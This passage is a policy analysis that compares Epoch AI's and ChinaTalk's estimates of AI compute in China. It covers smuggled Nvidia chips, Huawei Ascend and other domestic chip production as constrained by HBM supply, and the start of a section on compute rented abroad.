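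The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The table lists the difference of 50,000. These chips could be in storage or at another site, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many are in China ranges from none to all of them.

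Epoch AI then assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the 191,000 H100e to 153,000. Dividing by its median detection rate of 24.5% gives about 620,000. Epoch AI's own diversion estimate has a lower median, 530,000, and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI evidently discounts the reported cases more heavily than in this midpoint calculation, to about 130,000 H100e before dividing by the detection rate.

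The estimated total depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In the simplified calculation, it is about 440,000 H100e if none did and 810,000 if all did.

### The detection rate

No one has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI chose its detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it estimates detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

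The table shows 130,000 H100e divided by different rates. The last column adds the roughly 1.4 million H100e that, by ChinaTalk's count, China had legally imported or made itself.

| Detection rate | Smuggled H100e | Share of all compute in China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 49% |
| 24.5% | 530,000 | 28% |
| 33% | 390,000 | 22% |
| 60% | 220,000 | 14% |
| 80% | 160,000 | 11% |

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80% for this rate, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the footnote's version, because its median matches a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for a quantity that can vary several-fold. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval, which is 24.5% for 10 to 60% and 28% for 10 to 80%. With a median of 28%, the diversion estimate would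 fall from 530,000 to about 460,000 H100e, a small change given how uncertain the estimate is.

Applying one detection rate to every case is a bigger problem, because large operations involve more people and paperwork and are probably easier to find. Suppose investigators have already found every operation as large as the two at the top of the list, but only 10% of smaller-scale smuggling. The two large cases would then stay at about 129,000 H100e after the discount for accuracy, while the estimate for smaller cases would rise from 24,000 to 240,000. The total would be about 370,000, compared with 620,000 when the 24.5% rate applies to every case.

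More large cases may also become public. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors announced charges, and other investigations could be at that stage now.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate uses different evidence:

**Smuggled compute = number of sellers × chips per seller per year × H100e per chip ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers**

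Epoch AI took most of this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, about half to double the reported figure.

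Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. Sellers in news reports averaged about 200 chips a year, but some reports described single orders of 2,000 or more. The model therefore uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is about 1,600 chips per seller, and the midpoint for the number of sellers is about 75. Multiplying the two midpoints gives roughly 118,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with end users arranging the rest themselves. Including the rest raises the total to about 144,000.

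The uncertainty in the total depends heavily on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If every seller had the same volume, 75 of them could have sold anything from 15,000 to 900,000 chips. If each seller's volume were independent, large and small sellers would mostly offset each other, and the total would almost always be close to 200,000. It would be above 118,000 because a few very large sellers raise the average. Epoch AI assumes something in between, with part of each seller's volume depending on the state of the whole market. That seems sensible, since all the sellers face the same supply and border controls.

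Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 GPUs on sale in December 2024. This total is roughly consistent with the model, but some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on a public website.

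For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because there was less reporting on their number. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the H20 was unavailable. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in that period, including about $400 million through one seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. For 2024 and 2025 combined, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

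### Why the combined figure is 660,000

Epoch AI combines the two estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation that averages a random draw from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The median result is 660,000 H100e. This is higher than 615,000, the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight.

Averaging the two estimates raises the median because both are skewed, with a long tail of very high values. A high draw raises the average by more than a low draw reduces it. Suppose each method gave 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability. Each would have a median of 500,000, but averaging one draw from each would produce nine equally likely results with a median of 650,000.

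Combining lognormal curves fitted to Epoch AI's two published ranges, with 60% of the weight on the diversion range, gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published result.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because an error in one often offsets an error in the other. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two estimates are independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. A more cautious method would choose one of the two estimates at random in each run. With the same curves and weights, that gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of 190,000 to 1.9 million. The true uncertainty is probably between the results of the two methods.

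### Chip counts and chip models

Epoch AI's total is about 45% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e. Part of the difference is in how many chips the analysts think crossed the border, and part is in how powerful they think those chips were. Epoch AI's comparison separates the two:

| Year and estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
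| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 24% more chips than the CNAS model and 24% more compute per chip, so the two differences contribute equally to the gap in total compute. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while the CNAS model assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk and 19% more compute per chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI's mix has better support, because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model and both of the large diversion cases involve many B200s.

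ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is also not quite consistent with the CNAS figure it starts from. Grunewald and Fist's median is 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100e. Given the CNAS mix of models, those chips are equivalent to a little over 100,000 H100e, which lowers ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk's range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 adds the two years' low ends together and does the same with the high ends. This makes the range too wide, unless a high figure in one year guarantees a high figure in the next.

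The CNAS estimate relies mainly on smuggling through small sellers. Grunewald and Fist also considered a second channel, in which one to ten cloud companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99% of them, but they gave only about a 20% chance that it was active in 2024. The two cases that now dominate the evidence both involve orders of that size. Most of the allegedly smuggled chips date from 2025, so the CNAS judgment may have been right for 2024, but a model of later smuggling needs to include large buyers.

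All of these estimates can change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until news of the Supermicro case led it to raise the lower end of its estimate, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. Epoch AI's diversion formula is even more sensitive. With the detection rate fixed at 24.5%, adding the Supermicro case raises the simplified total by about 350,000 H100e, more than twice the compute alleged in the case. But if the model already allowed for undetected smuggling, some of that allowance was for operations like this one. Discovering a very large case should therefore raise the estimated detection rate as well as the sum of known cases, so the total should rise by less.

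Nvidia's sales put a rough upper limit on the number of smuggled chips. Through October 2025, the company had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is about 7% of that total, and its upper bound of about 1.1 million is 15%. Buyers outside the United States took perhaps a third of the 7 million. At the median, a fifth of the chips those buyers received would have had to end up in China. At the upper bound, the share would be nearly half, which is hard to believe given how many large data centers they were filling.

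### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Smuggling estimates can be checked against customs records, which don't depend on prosecutors or reporters. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Someone smuggling restricted chips out of Malaysia needs to hide them from Malaysian customs, which has required permits for shipments of US-made AI chips since 2025. The buyer in China has less reason to misreport them, because importing the chips breaks American law but not Chinese law. Servers containing the chips would then appear in China's import records but not in Malaysia's export records.

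Two seizures in Malaysia show that false declarations do happen. In June 2026, customs at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers worth about $13 million declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country that the report does not name. Neither shipment belongs in an estimate of China's stock, because customs stopped both.

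But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. China generally records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that pass through a free trade zone may not appear in a country's export figures. Two customs services may also put the same machine under different codes, as Taiwan and the United States did in early 2025. Some of the imports may not even be AI servers, since the codes don't distinguish them from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out.

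If smuggled AI servers accounted for the whole $3.2 billion gap, they would provide about 93,000 H100e as H100 servers or 172,000 H100e as B200 racks, at the prices used earlier to convert imports into compute. Resale prices for smuggled chips can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so if the importers declared what they paid, these amounts would be a third to a half smaller. Even the highest figure is only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000. Adding the gap to the known cases could also count some servers twice. The gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely, but it is weak evidence of the total amount smuggled.

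### Cases from 2026 and Nvidia's position

Later evidence has mostly confirmed that restricted chips reach China, but the documented quantities are far too small to test the models. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is around 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

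On November 30, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). This evidence is unusually good because it connects a particular machine in China with the country on its paperwork, but it covers only one server.

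Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in models from Chinese developers. This suggests that the developers had access to the chips, but they could have rented them legally in another country, so the finding doesn't justify a higher estimate of the hardware inside China.

Some of the chips may also have left China again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. The resale method counts all the chips a seller sells as part of China's stock, so any such exports would make its estimate too high. The amounts are unknown but probably small compared with the other uncertainties.

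Nvidia had long said it had no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China, but on December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

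Huang's account of Megaspeed supports Epoch AI's wide range for the case. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. But Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If investigators trace the 50,000 missing chips, they will settle the largest open question in the list of known cases.

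Nvidia could also help analysts avoid guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. Huang told the senators that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are. If Nvidia published how many chips it could locate outside China, analysts could set a ceiling on the number smuggled. The ceiling would be too high at first, because some chips the system couldn't locate might be in warehouses or on private networks, but it would fall as the system located more of them.

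## Estimating Chinese chip production

Chips from Chinese designers are the largest part of the compute in China. ChinaTalk puts them at about 904,000 H100e (90% interval 560,000 to 1.1 million), half of its national total. Huawei's Ascends make up more than three quarters of that. Huawei doesn't disclose how many it makes, so analysts either estimate how many it could make from its suppliers' parts or rely on reports of shipments.

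### The parts of an Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contains two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the logic dies on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into individual dies. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. A packaging company mounts the two logic dies and eight stacks on a base layer with wiring that carries data between them. A fault at this stage can waste all ten parts.

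The part that runs out first limits output:

**910Cs made = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8), multiplied by packaging yield**

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article for SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If Huawei gets 75% of them and uses half of its share for AI chips, it would have 270,000 wafers a year for those chips. At 35 working dies per wafer, they would yield 9.45 million dies. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 35 corresponds to a yield, or share of dies that work, of about 44%. This seems reasonable, since Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC.

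For memory, suppose that Huawei gets seven million stacks from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If 70% of the finished packages work, the two limits are:

- Dies: 9.45 million ÷ 2 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3 million chips
- Memory: 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 600,000 chips

Output is the lower number, 600,000 chips. But seven million stacks is a generous assumption, since Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about two million in 2026. With that supply, the formula gives 175,000 chips. They estimate 250,000 to 300,000, mainly because they don't subtract packaging losses.

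SMIC's dies would be enough for more than five times as many chips as the memory supply allows at the higher figure, and almost 19 times as many at the lower one. Huawei's output would therefore fall by half if CXMT made half as many memory stacks, but would not change if SMIC's yield were halved.

### How much memory CXMT made in 2026

Reports conflict on how much of CXMT's output in 2026 will be HBM. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean newspaper ET News, reported in May that the company was converting about 20% of its memory output to HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that HBM accounted for about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will rise to nearly 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026, less than half the 70,000 that a 20% share would be.

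Later evidence favors the lower estimate. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. Downing (2026) reported on November 25, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Even the lower wafer figures would overstate production if applied to the whole year, because 30,000 a month is the rate for the end of the year. Epoch AI, which uses the same SemiAnalysis figures, adjusts for this and also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so wafers that CXMT started after July 2026 count toward 2027. Together, these adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

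Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, supplied enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Each chip has four stacks of HBM, so the finished chips would contain 960,000 stacks. Allowing for a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have needed about 1.2 million stacks, far fewer than the seven million in the example.

### Huawei's new designs

The Ascend 950 series makes better use of scarce parts. Its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimeters each, down from 665 in the 910C. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a smaller die is more likely to have none. If half of the 910C's dies work, about two thirds of the smaller ones should. More of them also fit on a wafer, and together these two effects would raise the number of working dies per wafer from about 40 to more than 90.

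The 950DT is rated at about 0.51 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, but it needs half as many memory stacks. Each stack of HBM therefore supports a third more compute, so the eight-stack formula understates how much compute Huawei can produce once it switches to the 950DT.

Another version, the 950PR, doesn't use HBM. It probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. This gives it half the bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei intends the chip for processing prompts rather than generating answers.

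Epoch AI makes its 2026 estimate by matching each chip to a supply of memory. In the last column, a 950 counts as 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.79, which reproduces Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
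| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of this compute, and even that may be too high for 2026, given Downing's report. Downing also says that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without naming the manufacturer, so some of the 950DTs may use memory from a supplier not in the table. If Huawei finished none of the 240,000 chips before the end of the year, its output would be about 760,000 H100e.

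Shipments in the first half of the year already show that a forecast based only on Chinese HBM was too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China between January and June, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), nearly twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the whole year. They knew Huawei could use slower memory but considered it unsuitable for leading models, and they expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. HBM was scarce, as the formula implied, but Huawei had other memory to use.

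### Imported dies and memory

Huawei made most of its earlier Ascend chips with foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Blablová and Rahman give a lower figure of over two million. TSMC officially made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the authorities. TSMC maintains that it followed the rules.

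These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei shipped about 600,000 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, so even at a packaging yield of 70%, Huawei would have needed only 2.7 million.

McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of the dies. McGuire points to Huawei's plan to follow the 910C with a less powerful chip, which would make sense if Huawei was losing access to TSMC's dies. A teardown of a 910C also found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. But Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC supplied some of the dies in these years, and they expected the TSMC stock to last into 2026. The split between TSMC and SMIC remains uncertain because one teardown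 can't establish the proportions.

The memory came mainly from Samsung, which sold most of it legally. The US government announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month, of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

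Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million of these stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By its count, Huawei had since made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which used up 7.6 million stacks at a packaging yield of 80%.

The other 150,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast depend on smuggled HBM. Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. It estimated the amount from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors suspected of selling HBM to China, converting the excess revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Revenue can jump for many reasons, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

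### Whether chips with foreign parts count as domestic

An Ascend chip with TSMC dies and Samsung memory is designed in China, though mostly manufactured elsewhere. Classifying it as Chinese or foreign doesn't change the estimate of China's total stock, because the finished chip is in China either way, but it greatly changes the estimated shares of domestic and foreign chips within that total.

If an analyst counted every Ascend chip made before 2026 as smuggled because of its logic dies, ChinaTalk's figure for domestic production would fall from 904,000 H100e to about 200,000, and its figure for smuggled compute would rise from 452,000 to about 1.15 million. China's total would still be 1.8 million H100e.

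Counting these chips as domestic is more practical. Estimates of smuggling are based on finished Nvidia chips, so putting Ascends in a separate category avoids gaps and double counting. But the domestic figure is then a poor guide to how many chips China could make if foreign parts ran out. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects to use Chinese HBM are a better guide than the 800,000 Ascends that it estimates Huawei made in 2025.

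### Counting Ascends from analysts' figures

For the years before 2026, Epoch AI compares analysts' shipment estimates and chooses among them instead of modeling factories. For 2024, most analysts estimated shipments of 400,000 to 450,000 910Bs, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 910Cs. Epoch AI converts these chips to 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

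Estimates for 2025 differ more, especially on the mix of chip models. The last column counts a 910B as 0.32 H100e and a 910C as 0.76, except in Epoch AI's own total.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 545,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 378,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 228,000 for the 910C alone |
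| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein's count is only 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's in chips but 31% lower in compute, because it includes a smaller share of 910Cs, each of which provides more than twice the compute of a 910B. Epoch AI relies mostly on SemiAnalysis, whose work is much more detailed than the figures the press attributes to other analysts. This is sensible, but Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes Bernstein's estimate. IDC's count of just over 300,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2025 is consistent with either estimate, so a range starting at about 380,000 H100e would be safer.

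These counts also assume that the chips stay in China. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Any exports would reduce China's total, but they are unlikely to be large while Huawei can't meet demand at home.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon, a listed company in Beijing, offers a rare chance to count Chinese chips from company accounts. Its 2025 annual report says that it sold 117,436 units across all products. Nearly all of its revenue comes from the Siyuan 590, its AI chip for data centers, but the unit count also includes small, cheap chips for other devices. Epoch AI removes them as follows:

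1. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 were Siyuan 590s, leaving 13,900 small chips.
2. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan each.
3. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
4. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

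The estimate's weak point is the assumed price of the small chips. At half that price, Cambricon would have sold 14,400 of them and 103,000 Siyuan 590s, which is only 7% fewer. The 2024 figure also fits other evidence. Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year, and according to separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the estimated total.

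The speed of the chip is much less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e, which makes the 2025 sales worth about 28,500 H100e. Another published specification lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.35 H100e based on the H100's 16-bit rating. The same sales would then be worth 38,500 H100e, about a third more, so the estimate is uncertain even with good accounts.

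### The smaller makers

ChinaTalk gathered sales figures for nine designers besides Huawei:

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
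| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | about 1.2 million | about 204,000 |

Together they sold almost as many chips as Huawei but less than a third as much compute. Their average chip provides only 0.17 H100e, so counting units greatly exaggerates these companies' importance.

The figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame are also out of date, running only to about the middle of 2025. Doubling all three would add 28,000 H100e, or 3% of China's domestic total. ChinaTalk counts about 35,000 more Cambricon chips than Epoch AI does for 2024 and 2025 combined, but the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

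IDC's data suggest that these companies are growing quickly. Huawei's 572,000 chips were 28% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, so the whole market was about two million chips. T-Head's 7% share would be about 140,000 chips, Cambricon's 5% about 100,000, Kunlunxin's 4% about 80,000 and Hygon's 3% about 60,000. If their chips were no faster than before, these four companies added nearly 70,000 H100e in six months. Cambricon was well behind its reported target of 500,000 chips for the year.

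IDC also credits Nvidia with 678,000 chips in China in those six months. Licensed H200s had barely begun to arrive, so most of these chips were probably weaker models that needed no license. IDC's count is useful for tracking each company's growth, but its market shares are a poor guide to shares of compute.

### The US government's count

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's count for Huawei alone. The department can't have meant all the chips that Chinese companies sold, because IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped by Huawei in the first half of the year, and Cambricon's accounts show another 110,000 for the full year.

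Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Taken strictly, that definition would give a number close to zero, because CXMT was making so little HBM in 2025. The figure makes more sense as a count of chips with logic dies from SMIC, whatever memory they used. If so, the official and private counts could both be right, and most of the 2025 Ascend chips would have had TSMC dies. The department may also have been wrong, and Patel and colleagues believe that its number was far too low.

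McGuire treats 400,000 Ascends as a median estimate for 2025, and 800,000 as a very aggressive estimate that is double the highest public figure. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. His aggressive scenario is also close to Epoch AI's best estimate, which matters when interpreting his forecasts for later years.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output measured in H100e would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals that most favor Huawei. The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in chips because Nvidia's newest products are much faster.

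The projection for Huawei fits the shipments so far. Huawei shipped about 37% of its 2025 total in the first half of the year, based on IDC's figure for the half and SemiAnalysis's for the year. If that share is the same in 2026, the 572,000 chips shipped by June imply about 1.5 million for the year. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

McGuire's aggressive scenario assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, which also comes to about 4% of Nvidia's compute. The percentage is similar despite the larger number of chips because McGuire uses different assumptions for both companies. In this scenario, Huawei falls to 2% in 2027.

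Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. The Huawei chips in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's output by that measure. The 950PR lowers the figure because it accounts for half of the chips but less than a third of their total bandwidth.

For later years, Epoch AI's main projection includes only Ascends with Chinese HBM. By that stricter count, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

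| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined advantage in compute | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory shortage eases greatly in this projection, but Huawei's slower chips offset most of the benefit. Huawei therefore catches up much more slowly than one would expect from CXMT's expansion alone.

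### The case for faster growth

The best reason to expect more from Huawei is that it has already beaten a well-informed forecast. Patel and colleagues expected its output to fall in 2026, but it nearly doubled in the first half of the year. Huawei had redesigned its products around the memory it could get, a change that analysts who assumed fixed inputs for each 910C would have missed. It could redesign them again if its memory supply changes.

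China also has plenty of logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, and that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by another third in 2027. Huawei is building its own factories.

Memory may become less scarce too. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, partly because of government pressure. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes early production of a faster generation of HBM, which T-Head and Cambricon are testing for possible use in 2027. If those tests succeed, Huawei will have more competition for CXMT's memory, so China's total chip production could grow faster than Huawei's.

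Huawei has also moved up its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960DT, which should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times. However, a launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, and Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

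Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under generous assumptions. Five million 910Cs would equal 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's projected output for 2026. Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies process two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That single year's output would still be 13 to 20 times all the Chinese-made compute that ChinaTalk counted in April 2026.

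## Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but until November 2026 they could rent as many as foreign data centers would offer. ChinaTalk estimates they had access to about 1.03 million H100e by renting, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is higher than its figure for all Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk considers it the least certain number in its count.

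### Why tenants are hard to identify

Cloud companies don't publish their customers' nationalities. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. As far as King (2026) is aware, providers don't share this figure with the US government either (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

In Southeast Asia, it is often unclear who uses a data center. Garcia Herrero (2026) finds in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 84% of the region's data centers are colocation sites, where an operator rents out space to other companies, so the operator's name doesn't show who uses the chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These percentages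 cover data center capacity of all kinds, not only AI chips.

Even when a cloud provider is known to have Chinese customers, the share of its chips they use may be unknown. Nvidia reportedly now requires foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider that complies could still earn up to 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers, and that share could change with each new contract. The largest deals are more stable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned compute for five to seven years.

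### Adding up known projects

ChinaTalk's estimate works from the bottom up:

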